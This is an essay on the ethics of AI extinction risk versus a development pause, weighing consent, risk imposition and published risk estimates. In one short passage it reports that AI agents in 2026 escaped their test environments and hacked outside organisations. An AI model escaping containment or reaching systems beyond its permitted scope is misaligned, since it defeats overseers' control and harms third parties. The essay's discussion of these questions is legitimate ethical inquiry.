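# Is an AI pause without consent more objectionable than AI risk without consent?

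## What is being imposed, and by whom?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of their researchers believe that the systems these companies hope to build next could kill every human being. The companies continue the work without having asked the people who would die. Their critics want governments to pause the work or stop it permanently. But governments would also be imposing that decision on people who had not agreed to it. For example, a patient whose disease advanced AI might have helped to cure would wait longer for the cure, and might die waiting. Each side can therefore accuse the other of imposing something serious on people without their consent.

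An imposition is an act or policy that changes what happens to people, or what they may do, without their agreement. The word doesn't imply wrongdoing. A tax is an imposition, and so is the smoke from a neighbour's bonfire. *Proceeding* means continuing to develop and deploy more capable AI at roughly the pace developers choose. It changes what happens to people by exposing them to some risk of *catastrophe*, an outcome in which advanced AI kills most or all people or permanently removes humanity from control. A *pause* is a halt to the development of more capable AI for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. It changes what happens to people by delaying benefits they would have had. Where the law enforces it, a pause also changes what people may do, because it forbids developers to build more capable AI and customers to buy it. A *ban* is a prohibition with no fixed end date.

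### The risk

Nobody knows how to measure the probability that AI kills everyone, so the published figures are people's judgements. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic (alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend), put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, under human control. His estimate helped set off a public alarm in September 2026. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) later applied the figure to a much shorter period. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path, in a statement that appeared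 in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a higher number. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (3 October 2026), he puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, and says that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He doesn't claim the number is precise. It reflects several basic disagreements about AI that he thinks will stay unresolved until it is too late to change course, so it can be read as close to a refusal to bet on either side of them. He still takes it as a reason to pause now.

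Some of the numbers people quote alongside these are for a different event. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25% in 2025 as the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies the current technology, puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Axios reported both figures.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped their test environments and hacked outside organisations. LeCun blames the people who designed those environments and considers the incidents wholly preventable. If he is right about extinction, continuing AI development imposes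 almost no catastrophic risk on people, while a pause meant to prevent extinction would take something from them and give them almost nothing in return.

Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, doubts extinction forecasts for a different reason. He calls them "prophecies" because they all depend on assumptions that nobody can test. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) endorsed his view. But Vermeer and his RAND colleagues had also written that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out", and doubts about all the forecasts are not evidence that the true risk is close to zero. The forecasts do vary widely. The Irish Times cited a group of nine forecasters who in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200, and a larger study in which experts and people with good forecasting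 records gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by the end of this century. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the lower figure is nearer the truth, but her main conclusion is that the forecasters are clueless.

Even the low figure is less comforting than it looks, because the risk falls on everybody at once. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, points out that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, at today's population, a 0.38% risk comes to about 31 million expected deaths and a 10% risk to about 820 million. A 10% risk of extinction also means that each person has a 10% chance of being killed by AI.

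The developers are primarily the ones imposing this risk, since they build the systems. In *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also blames governments, calling it "a total dereliction of duty" for them to let private companies gamble with every human life. Russell believes that each of the main chief executives wants to stop but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would throw the executive out. A developer might therefore argue that the danger would exist without its own contribution, but that shows at most that one company's withdrawal would change little, not that the companies together impose nothing.

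### Four things called a pause

A pause could be a company's voluntary halt, a statutory moratorium, a treaty or an open-ended ban, and an objection to one may not apply to another.

A voluntary halt has already happened. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would extend the delay if its safety and security work had not gone well enough by then. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reported that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next ones, though Amodei had recommended 60 to 90. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks a very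 substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic chose to pause, so no law took away anyone's liberty. Its customers will get the next model later, but it is hard to see what claim they had to a product Anthropic has decided not to make yet, and a rival may sell them something similar in the meantime. But the rival's freedom to keep working also makes the pause less effective, since most of the risk continues with that work.

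Under a statutory moratorium, a legislature forbids the work until some date or condition. A U.S. Senate bill from March 2026 would stop the construction of data centres, without restricting the models themselves, until Congress passed a law to safeguard the public from AI. The closer case is the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. That bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The state would compel people who would rather continue, with a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison, according to Sanders's office. A moratorium has force only where the legislature has jurisdiction. If developers abroad keep going, people at home bear the burden of the halt and still face much of the original risk.

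A treaty is the obvious remedy, because each state would promise the others to enforce the halt at home. Gowers writes that Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who has left mathematical research for AI safety, readily admits that a treaty to slow AI would probably do far more for safety in the short term than the theoretical work he is organising. The Sanders and Casar bill would make it American policy to pursue such agreements. But a treaty would also impose the pause on more people. Only a few countries host frontier developers, and if they agreed to stop, patients everywhere would wait, including those in countries that had signed nothing.

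The same bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, which Sanders and Casar define broadly enough to include systems that match human capabilities across a wide range of tasks. A moratorium delays the benefits of AI until the regulator is ready, but this ban would deny people all the benefits of the forbidden systems unless a later legislature repealed it. A broader definition would therefore increase the loss by forbidding more systems that might have been useful.

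People who argue for these measures have so far imposed nothing. Irving published an essay. A new group called Irreplaceable is paying for a campaign to halt all frontier development, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported in early December, but it has no power to halt anything. Only a state that enacts and enforces a pause imposes one, and at the time of that report American lawmakers had not agreed on any AI bill. The United States did have a voluntary accord, which six technology executives had signed with President Trump in September. One can fault an advocate for recommending a bad law, but not for imposing one. Developers, by contrast, are already building. A fair comparison has to set their conduct beside a pause that some government has put into force, and most of what anyone can say about such a pause is conditional.

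### Who bears what

Everyone alive bears the risk of catastrophe, including AI developers and people who have never used an AI product. Véliz suspects that many technology executives overrate the protection their fortunes and bunkers would give them. She adds in The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions. Developers and their investors, unlike a farmer in Malawi, stand to make a great deal of money if things go well.

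Patients have the strongest objection to a pause. Bove notes that the industry says AI will eventually bring enormous advances in medical research. What a patient would lose from a pause depends on whether those advances come at all, how soon they come, and whether she would live to benefit from them. The industry has an interest in this forecast, and a reader who distrusts extinction estimates because nobody can test them has some reason to distrust promised cures too. Patients are also among those whom AI puts at risk. An extinction would kill both an eighty-year-old man with a failing heart and a healthy five-year-old girl, but a five-year delay in medicine threatens him far more than her.

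Developers would lose the liberty to build what they want, and users the liberty to buy it. A pause in development would leave existing systems in use, so most users would only go without something they have never had. A researcher who has given her career to the work would lose much more.

How to count people not yet born depends on a philosophical choice. A *person-affecting view* counts only the interests of people who exist, or will exist whatever is chosen. On this view, if AI kills everyone, the loss of the generations who would have followed adds nothing to the case against running the risk. On a view that does count those generations, their loss strengthens that case enormously. Counting them adds much less to the case against a pause, since a delay of some years in the 2020s would hardly matter to someone born in 2150, although a ban that lasted until then would.

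### Objections and verdicts

An imposition can be objectionable and still be the right thing to do. Suppose a wildfire is moving towards a town, and the fire service clears a firebreak by bulldozing a house whose owner is away and never agreed. She has a serious objection even if the firebreak saves the town and the fire service was right to act. Her objection is a reason for regret and compensation, and perhaps for asking whether the bulldozer could have gone round the house. It is also common for a decision to be wrong without giving anyone such a serious objection. A city that spends its road budget on an ugly fountain has chosen badly, but no resident has suffered anything comparable to losing a house.

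AI policies can also be objectionable even when their outcomes are good. A pause might save more lives than it loses, but a woman who died because it delayed her treatment would still have had an objection to it, which the net saving of lives does not remove. Likewise, proceeding might turn out very well, and people could still object that those who chose to proceed had no right to take the risk. Which imposition is more objectionable therefore depends on which faces the stronger objection, not on which policy is best. Someone could consistently hold that a pause is the better policy and also the more objectionable imposition.

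Philosophers often compare objections of this sort as *complaints*. A complaint is an objection that one person can raise, on her own behalf, to a policy or to the principle that permits it. Complaints therefore do not add up across people as lives do, and no one can raise Gowers's eight million expected lives as her own complaint. The nearest thing to a complaint here is the change in one person's own chance of dying, which is compared with what she or someone else would lose through delay.

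The two impositions may differ in four ways. The first is the kind of act. Developers appear to create a danger, whereas a state that delays a cure may be harming patients or only failing to help them. The second is the baseline, the state of affairs against which an act counts as a harm, a benefit or neither. A pause takes nothing from anyone if the baseline is a world in which AI stays as it is, but it may deprive dying patients of a cure if the baseline is a world in which development continues. The third is the size of the loss, which depends on the disputed probabilities and on how much good a delay would withhold. The fourth is authority. A legislature that enacts a pause can claim authority from the voters who elected it, and a company's board cannot, but those voters are a small part of the world's population, and either decision would affect nearly everyone.

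## Could people consent to either?

The simplest way to avoid imposing something on people is to ask for their consent first. Medicine has the most developed account of consent, because doctors routinely do dangerous things to patients. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient gives *informed consent* when she is capable of making the decision, her doctor has told her what she needs to know, she understands it, and she agrees voluntarily.

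A patient can also refuse, or change her mind after agreeing. If she does, the doctor may not go ahead with any substantial treatment, even if every physician in the hospital recommends it and other people would benefit. A Jehovah's Witness, for example, may turn down a blood transfusion that would save his life. The main exception is for refusals that put other people in severe danger.

### Asking eight billion people

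Suppose a developer tried to meet this standard by writing to everyone alive before training its next model. The letter would have to describe the risk of catastrophe, and published estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone range from under 1% to near certainty, the view in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Such a wide range need not invalidate the consent. Bioethicists generally accept that volunteers for an early drug trial can give informed consent before anyone knows the side effects, so the developer could honestly write that nobody knows how likely the catastrophe is. A government planning a pause would have to admit as much uncertainty in its own letter, because nobody knows which treatments the pause would delay or by how many years.

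Understanding the letter would be less of an obstacle than one might expect. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that a person only has to understand that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he would be agreeing to. An adult who knows nothing about how companies train AI can still understand that it might kill her family.

Some people would consent to AI development because they are dying and have little to lose. Their consent is real even if they are desperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the lack of a decent alternative made consent involuntary, no very sick person could consent to an unpleasant drug that would save her life. But dying people can consent only for themselves, and the risk they accept also falls on other people.

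The serious difficulty is that some people would refuse. A volunteer can avoid the risks of a drug trial by declining to take part, and the trial can continue without her. Refusing AI development wouldn't protect her in the same way, because if the developer continued with everyone else's agreement, any catastrophe that killed them would kill her too. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016), found the same difficulty with plans to alter the climate, for example by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere, since no one can opt out of the effects. A pause also raises this problem, because a patient who refuses it can't arrange for AI research to continue for her alone.

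The case for requiring informed consent outside medicine is stronger for AI development than for traffic rules. Hardly anyone thinks governments need each citizen's permission to change traffic rules, even though the changes alter how many people die on the roads. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the need for full informed consent tends to grow as an intervention becomes riskier and more controversial, and as the people carrying it out have more conflicts of interest and less supervision. Training frontier models is risky and controversial, and the companies that do it profit from it under little supervision. By those criteria, it needs a very demanding form of consent, which nobody could obtain from eight billion people.

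### A veto for everyone

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal just as the bridge starts to lift. The driver asks his passenger, who is travelling with two close relatives, whether they should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passenger declines. Häggström observes that the driver at least had the courtesy to ask. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has asked few or none of the people whose lives he may be risking.

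In the taxi, one person's refusal is enough reason not to jump because the others lose almost nothing by waiting. Suppose instead that one of the relatives is having a heart attack and the hospital is on the far side of the canal. She begs the driver to jump, and her brother begs him not to. Whether or not the driver jumps, he acts against the will of someone in the car.

AI puts everyone in this second taxi, and a rule of unanimous consent leads to a deadlock:

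1. Either development proceeds at roughly the pace developers choose, or something halts it.
2. At least one person objects to each of these.
3. A course that changes what happens to people is permissible only if all of them consent to it.
4. So neither course is permissible, although one of them is bound to happen.

Adding a compromise, such as slower development, doesn't help, because someone will object to that too. The second premise is hard to deny. Häggström objects to proceeding, and an old man with a failing heart may well object to a pause. The problem is the third premise. It makes both courses wrong for the same reason, so it gives no grounds for thinking one worse than the other. Counting the objectors on each side would rank them, but the ranking would then rest on majority rule.

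Häggström writes that if everyone had a veto, no project that affected many people could go ahead, and the technological progress that has created so much wealth would stop. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson wouldn't call anything less than a veto informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström concludes that informed consent, a medical concept, doesn't suit projects on this scale. But he considers only vetoes against the project. If everyone has a veto over what happens to them, the people who want the project to continue can also veto its prohibition.

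Some philosophers have tried to defend a collective version of informed consent. Jukka Varelius argues in a 2009 paper that a veto can have some uses in collective decisions. A possible example is a village's veto over a dam that would flood only that village. The veto might be reasonable because the villagers are few and all stand to lose the same thing. Varelius's 2008 paper considers another objection, that informed consent only lets people accept or reject a plan that someone else has drawn up. This objection would apply strongly to a worldwide vote on AI. If the ballot offered only "proceed" and "pause", someone who wanted developers to keep working on medical systems and stop everything else would have no way to say so.

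### Agreeing to danger and agreeing to delay

Supporters of a pause can escape the deadlock by rejecting the third premise. They can say that you need a person's consent to endanger her, but not to withhold a benefit she has no right to. A patient who may die without the next available kidney has something to complain about if it goes to someone ahead of her on the list, but the hospital doesn't need her permission to give it to them. A scientist who abandons a promising drug to change careers doesn't need permission from the patients it might have cured. If a pause is like these cases, only proceeding with AI development requires everyone's consent.

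On this view, developers would have no veto either. A police officer who stops the taxi driver from jumping the bridge doesn't ask for the driver's agreement. Some developers might agree to a pause anyway. Grill (2009) points out in *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* that people often would rather nobody had a certain option than everybody had it. A man might like to be able to dump his rubbish in the city park, but would gladly give that up if it stopped everyone else from doing it. If Russell is right that the chief executives of the main AI companies want to stop and can't do so alone, they would welcome the restrictions of a binding pause. The pause would still restrict engineers and customers who disagree, and Grill starts from the liberal principle that restricting a competent person's options always needs a justification.

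The reply is good, but it depends on the distinction between *doing and allowing*, or between causing harm and failing to prevent it. The olive grower gives up his own project, but a government that enforces a pause stops a willing company from making a cure and offering it to a willing patient. This isn't obviously just a failure to help her. The kidney case doesn't settle the matter, because the hospital gives the kidney to another patient with a better claim, whereas a pause leaves the cure unmade.

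The reply also depends on a baseline, because a pause counts as merely withholding a benefit from the patient only when compared with the medicine available today. The definition of consent requires a baseline too. Most philosophers hold that a person's consent is involuntary if someone obtains it by threatening to make her seriously worse off than she is or should be, and applying that test requires first knowing how well off she should be.

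People who want to proceed can also dispute that they are endangering anyone on balance. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to make extinction from AI a serious subject, published *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in 2026. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* quotes him as saying that developing superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is mortality. But surgery is a standard case where informed consent is required. Even a surgeon who is certain that an operation is a good bet must ask the patient, who may refuse even if the disease will kill him. Bostrom's comparison, if it is right, supports the claim that building superintelligence may be in people's interests, but it doesn't justify building it without asking them.

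The comparison leaves out that the operation would be performed on everyone at once. Imagine conjoined twins, both competent adults, who share a heart that will fail within a few years. One wants a risky operation that might save them both, and the other refuses. Most people would probably say that the surgeon must not operate, even though the willing twin will then die, and that the hospital may stop a second surgeon who is ready to go ahead. This seems to me the best argument for treating the two refusals differently, because the willing twin can't have the operation unless the surgeon also operates on someone who has refused it.

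The comparison with surgery supports a pause only to the extent that exposing someone to a risk is like operating on her. Drivers expose pedestrians to a small risk of death every day without asking them. On LeCun's view of AI, a developer does nothing worse than a careful driver does, but on Irving's view, the developer is much closer to the surgeon.

### Consent that nobody stated

A defender of either course might say that people have already given it *tacit consent*, meaning consent expressed by conduct instead of words. A patient tacitly consents to a blood test, for example, when a nurse shows her the needle and she holds out her arm. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so perhaps they have tacitly accepted the AI industry's risks.

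A woman who asks a chatbot to improve her job application doesn't know that she might be consenting to a risk of extinction, so she fails the first condition in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*. She also can't refuse the risk, because closing her account would leave her just as exposed to it. The patient's outstretched arm counts as consent only because patients and nurses share a convention about what it means, and no such convention exists for chatbots. Even a user who had read every extinction forecast would have agreed only to use a finished product, not to let the company build a more dangerous one. Chatbot use also can't show consent from the many people who have never used one.

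A more ambitious version, which Wong calls *implied consent*, infers from people's endorsement of one technology that they would endorse another with a similar level of risk. He objects that this requires an objective measure of risk, and that people's values vary between parts of life and change over time. The inference would also let experts who claimed to know the measure decide for everyone else. It is hard to apply to AI if the risk is high, because people accept the dangers of cars and aeroplanes, but no product on sale carries a 10% chance of killing everybody. If the true risk is close to zero, comparable products may exist, so whether people have implicitly consented would depend on the probability that the forecasters dispute.

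The same inference is no stronger for a pause. Citizens tolerate regulators keeping new medicines off the market until companies have tested them, even though a few people die in the meantime. One could infer that they would accept a short pause in AI for the same reason, but it would be a stretch to infer that they would accept an open-ended ban.

*Hypothetical consent* is the consent a person would give under specified conditions. Doctors rely on something like it when they can't find out what an unconscious patient wants. They treat her because most people would agree to treatment and nothing suggests that she is an exception. Political philosophers have used a version in which the conditions are ideal and the people choosing are fully rational.

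The method's answer depends entirely on the conditions. A person who cares only about her own life expectancy and believes that superintelligence could extend it enormously might accept a large risk of dying soon. According to Häggström, Bostrom's calculation, which is restricted to people now alive, favours launching immediately in some cases even if the chance of doom is 95%. A person who cares most about avoiding the worst outcome would choose a pause. Wong reports a more general objection, originally from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin: nobody has actually agreed to anything, so the argument's force must come from the values behind the conditions, and one could appeal to those values directly. Wong also doubts that a single set of conditions would be acceptable to everyone when a technology could change what a good life is.

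Häggström thinks the average person would reject Bostrom's trade. If you asked her what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to a thousand, he writes, she wouldn't say 95%, 20% or even 1%. She would think the question was crazy. He is guessing, since he asked nobody, and answers to such a strange question would probably vary with the wording. But he has found the weak point in any appeal to hypothetical consent here. Doctors guess what an unconscious patient would say because they can't ask her, but most of the people at risk from AI can be asked.

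### A solid majority of the world

In 2025 Häggström wrote that companies should not proceed without democratically legitimate collective consent, which would require elections centred on AI risk and voters who were well informed about it. He thought this necessary even if no catastrophe followed, because success would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society. By 2026 he was calling for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population", which he considered a reasonable condition for the most momentous action in history. He conceded that it would be "a bit much" to require literally everyone to agree, which would amount to a blanket prohibition.

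Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper contains not a word about consent, and calls the omission shockingly elitist. This is a little unfair as a criticism of the calculation, since one can work out how a gamble would affect people's life expectancy without discussing who has the right to take it. But the complaint is right as a warning to anyone who would use the paper to set policy. Häggström anticipates the defence that Bostrom only calculated what follows from one perspective and recommended nothing. He answers that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he leaves for later.

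When a few companies foresee that AI might kill everyone, it makes sense to ask whether they should seek other people's consent. Someone might object that collective consent is a strange thing to demand now, since nobody asked humanity whether it wanted agriculture or the steam engine. But no small group planned the spread of agriculture while warning that it might kill everyone.

A harder objection is that a majority can't consent for the minority. Grill distinguishes group consent from democratic decision-making. Patients on a ward, for example, can't vote to operate on one of their number. A vote may justify a policy in some other way, but the people who lost have still not agreed to it. Grill argues that if groups can consent at all, their consent must depend on more than the size of the majority.

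In Sparta, the warriors spend hot afternoons lying around in a shady courtyard. To encourage training, a decree would forbid this. Of the warriors, 81% welcome the decree, although they wouldn't train any more than they do now. The other 19% find the training almost unbearable and get through it only because of the friends they meet in the courtyard. In Athens, a decree would build such a courtyard. There, 81% of the soldiers are close to despair from lack of conversation, while the other 19% dislike the idea but would only have to walk slightly farther to the fields. Although the percentages are the same, an Athenian captain could fairly report that his soldiers welcome the decree, and a Spartan captain could not.

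A vote on AI could resemble Sparta whichever side won. Suppose 81% of people supported a long pause because they found AI mildly unpleasant, and the other 19% had illnesses that only AI would cure in time. It would be odd to say humanity had consented to the pause. Now suppose 81% voted to proceed because they wanted better software, and 19% voted against because they didn't want to die. The majority would be risking their own lives too, which makes their choice less selfish than the one in Sparta, but the minority still wouldn't have consented.

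One could repair the rule by giving more weight to the votes of people who stand to gain or lose more. Grill considers rules of this kind and shows that if one counts each person's net gain or loss whether or not she agreed, her consent affects the result only in that restrictions may be worse for people who don't want them. Once everyone's gains and losses count equally, the rule becomes ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Grill doesn't finally choose between the rules, but the analysis is a problem for anyone who hoped consent would settle the question about AI, because a simple headcount ignores what people have at stake, and a rule that takes full account of their stakes no longer requires their consent.

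Häggström's threshold also relies on an unstated default. Suppose 45% of the world wanted to proceed, 40% wanted a pause and 15% had no opinion. Neither side would have a majority, so if both courses needed one, we would be back in the deadlock. Häggström avoids this by requiring a majority only for building superintelligence. Without one, developers must wait. He may be right, but he can't justify that default by appealing to consent. It depends on the view that waiting needs no permission, which his opponents reject.

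Citizens' assemblies might at least produce better-informed answers than a referendum. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "collective consent assemblies" to decide how companies may use people's data, partly because different users' data is so often interlinked. The risk from AI is even more interlinked, because one person can't accept it without her neighbour bearing it too. An assembly could also draw up its own options, which a person given a consent form can't do. But people outside the assembly would not have consented unless they had first agreed to let it decide for them.

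Wong argues that the kind of consent people demand reflects their political ideals. Those who think a decision is legitimate only if everyone subject to it has taken part will insist on asking everyone, whereas those who favour representative democracy may be satisfied if people would accept the institutions that decide. This doesn't favour either course, since a legislature could choose to halt AI or to let it continue.

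### Children and people not yet born

A five-year-old can't give informed consent, so when she needs an operation her parents decide for her. Parents could also decide for their children about AI. If their child is healthy, they might well refuse the risk and accept the delay, since she has a long life to lose and can probably wait for better medicine. Parents whose child has a fatal disease might accept the risk to avoid the delay. Letting parents decide for their children therefore adds people to both sides without resolving the disagreement.

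Children also complicate Häggström's majority, because the world's population, read literally, includes people too young to consent. If three people in ten were too young, more than 71% of those old enough to answer would have to say yes for a majority of everyone alive to have agreed. If parents answered for their children, large families would have more say than small ones. Häggström doesn't say how he would count children.

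People who don't yet exist can't appoint anyone to speak for them. Wong notes that a strict requirement of explicit consent would still require theirs, which is impossible to obtain. Some people have objected to altering heritable genes for this reason. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that the debate rests on confusion and that the principle of informed consent gives no reason to restrict such engineering. His conclusion carries over to AI, because if it were wrong to affect future people without their consent, it would be wrong to build superintelligence, to ban it, or to have children.

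Future people can still have interests, and a government can consider those interests without anyone's consent. Whether there will be future people depends on the kind of catastrophe. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be born later who could object that they weren't asked. If AI permanently removes humanity from control, people may be born for centuries into a world they had no part in choosing and can't change. A permanent ban would also bind people who had no part in choosing it, but they could repeal it as long as humans still governed themselves.

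## Is it wrong to expose people to a risk that may never materialise?

Suppose AI companies build superintelligence without asking anyone, nobody dies, and several diseases disappear. A developer might then say that he never needed anyone's consent, because he only exposed people to a risk that never materialised, whereas a surgeon who operates without permission cuts someone open.

Philosophers test this defence on a game of Russian roulette. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, describes a woman whose housemate points a loaded revolver at her while she sleeps and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the housemate never plays again. If the woman never finds out, she suffers no injury or fright, and her life goes on exactly as it would have done.

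If someone's housemate points a revolver at her and pulls the trigger for fun, she still seems to have something to object to when the chamber is empty. The philosopher Martin Smith points out in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition* that no amount of fun could justify pulling the trigger, that a bystander could use force to prevent it, and that the state could punish it severely. These are the usual signs that someone has infringed a right, and they are present whether or not the gun fires. If AI developers are like the housemate, they may be wronging people now, even if the catastrophe never happens.

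### What the sleeper can object to

The most direct explanation is that people have a right not to be put at risk, as well as a right not to be harmed. In 1997 David McCarthy defended a bold version of this view, that exposing someone to even a tiny risk infringes that person's right. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose essay "Imposing Risks" philosophers often cite for cases like this one, saw the appeal of such a right but, according to Bowen, didn't think we have it.

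John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher, explains the wrong as a loss of autonomy, most fully in his 2017 book *Imposing Risk*. By analogy, if I set a hidden trap in a field you cross every day, I have taken away your option of stepping there safely, even if you never step there. With enough traps, you would have no safe way to live your life. Bowen objects that the sleeper isn't choosing anything when the trigger clicks, so it is hard to name an option she has lost. The account also couldn't explain why it is wrong to play roulette on a baby, who has no autonomy to lose yet. This matters for AI because babies are among the people at risk.

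A third view is that only harm wrongs people. On this view the housemate is reckless, and we have good reason to stop her, but the sleeper has no grievance afterwards because nothing happened to her. One could keep this principle and still say the housemate wronged the sleeper by calling the risk itself a harm. Bowen has a good argument against that. Suppose someone exposes one man to a 50% chance of an electric shock and another to a 25% chance of the same shock, and both men get it. If risk were a harm, the first man would have suffered more than the second, but they suffered the same shock. Bowen concludes that risk isn't a harm. He still thinks it matters morally, so he doesn't accept that only harm wrongs people.

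The harm view also makes wrongdoing depend heavily on luck. *Is Risk a Harm?* (Finkelstein, 2003) sets out the argument that two people who take the same unjustified risk are morally equal even if only one of them kills someone, because neither controlled the result. Applied to AI, the harm view has the odd consequence that developers have wronged everyone if AI kills everyone, but no one if development goes well.

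A defender of the harm view can still criticise developers before any harm occurs, just as they can criticise a drunk driver who hasn't hit anyone yet. But their objection is only that the expected harm is too great, so a large enough expected benefit would answer it, no matter who benefits. If people have a right not to be put at risk, the prospect of benefits to others isn't enough to override it.

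### Toast, cars and flu

If everyone had an absolute right not to be exposed to any risk, however small, hardly anyone could do anything. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Smith observes that when a man makes toast, there is some chance, perhaps one in billions, that he starts a fire that kills his neighbour. Driving to work endangers pedestrians, and flying endangers people on the ground.

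In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Nicholas Decker argues that we might run somebody over on the way to work or give someone flu by talking to him, so the risk of death that AI development imposes on others can't settle whether it is wrong. *My thoughts on AI safety*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, extends the point to other technologies. It argues that one can imagine synthetic biology, social media or even video games leading to disaster, and that a species too afraid of extinction to invent anything would be spending its time badly.

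Decker is right that some risks to others are permissible. He also claims that anyone who argues about the size of the risk has conceded that only consequences matter, but this doesn't follow. If the chance that a guest is allergic to peanuts is one in a million, a host may serve a dish containing them without asking, but if it is one in ten, he must ask first. He can reach both conclusions without adding up the other guests' pleasure.

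McCarthy himself replies that people may infringe a right when they have a strong enough reason. If I will die without a drug that is in your cupboard, I may take it without asking. In the same way, a driver may infringe pedestrians' rights in order to get to work. Smith finds this hard to accept when the risk comes from making toast. Preferring toast to bread is a trivial reason, so the neighbour's right would have to be even more trivial to give way to it, and such a right isn't worth much. The problem is smaller for AI, because neither the risk nor the hoped-for benefit is trivial. On McCarthy's view, developers are infringing the rights of about eight billion people and need a good enough reason to justify it.

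### How small is small enough?

The obvious repair is to set a threshold, so that people have a right only against risks above a certain size. Smith gives two examples against this. In one, the threshold is one in 500,000. The housemate puts a single bullet in one of 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, picks a revolver at random and fires it at the sleeper. The risk is now one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but she still shouldn't do it.

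The second example comes from McCarthy. A man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond he shares with one neighbour, the neighbour has a one in a thousand chance of exposure to a harmful dose. If he dumps it in a river, each of the million people downstream has a one in a million chance. A rule that forbids only individual risks above a threshold between those two numbers would rule out the pond but allow the river, where he is more likely than not to harm somebody.

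In the river example, independent risks of one in a million would harm about one person. A one in a million risk of extinction gives each person the same chance of death, but either nobody dies or everybody does. Häggström counts expected deaths, as Gowers does, and gets 8,000 for a model with that risk, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He won't call the release forbidden on that ground alone, because the calculation multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and decision theorists disagree about whether such calculations are a good guide to action. At the other extreme, he wouldn't object to a risk of one in 10<sup>30</sup>. He thinks the chance that crossing a street sets off a global catastrophe is probably greater than that, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war.

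The published estimates for AI are far above these numbers. Even the forecast of a 0.38% chance of extinction this century is about 1,900 times Smith's illustrative threshold. Only someone who thinks, as LeCun does, that the forecasters are badly wrong can use a threshold to excuse developers.

Even someone who finds LeCun persuasive has to allow for the chance that he is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the failure rate of a familiar component, which engineers know from long experience, with experts' estimates for a new type. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson adds that for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be most of the risk. Suppose you are 95% sure that LeCun is right and there is no danger, and give the other 5% to Irving's view that the chance of everyone dying is about one half. Your overall estimate of that chance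 is then 2.5%. This reasoning could be used to condemn almost any invention if giving 5% to a view like Irving's needed no justification. It does need one, and the two sides disagree about whether the arguments about AI justify it.

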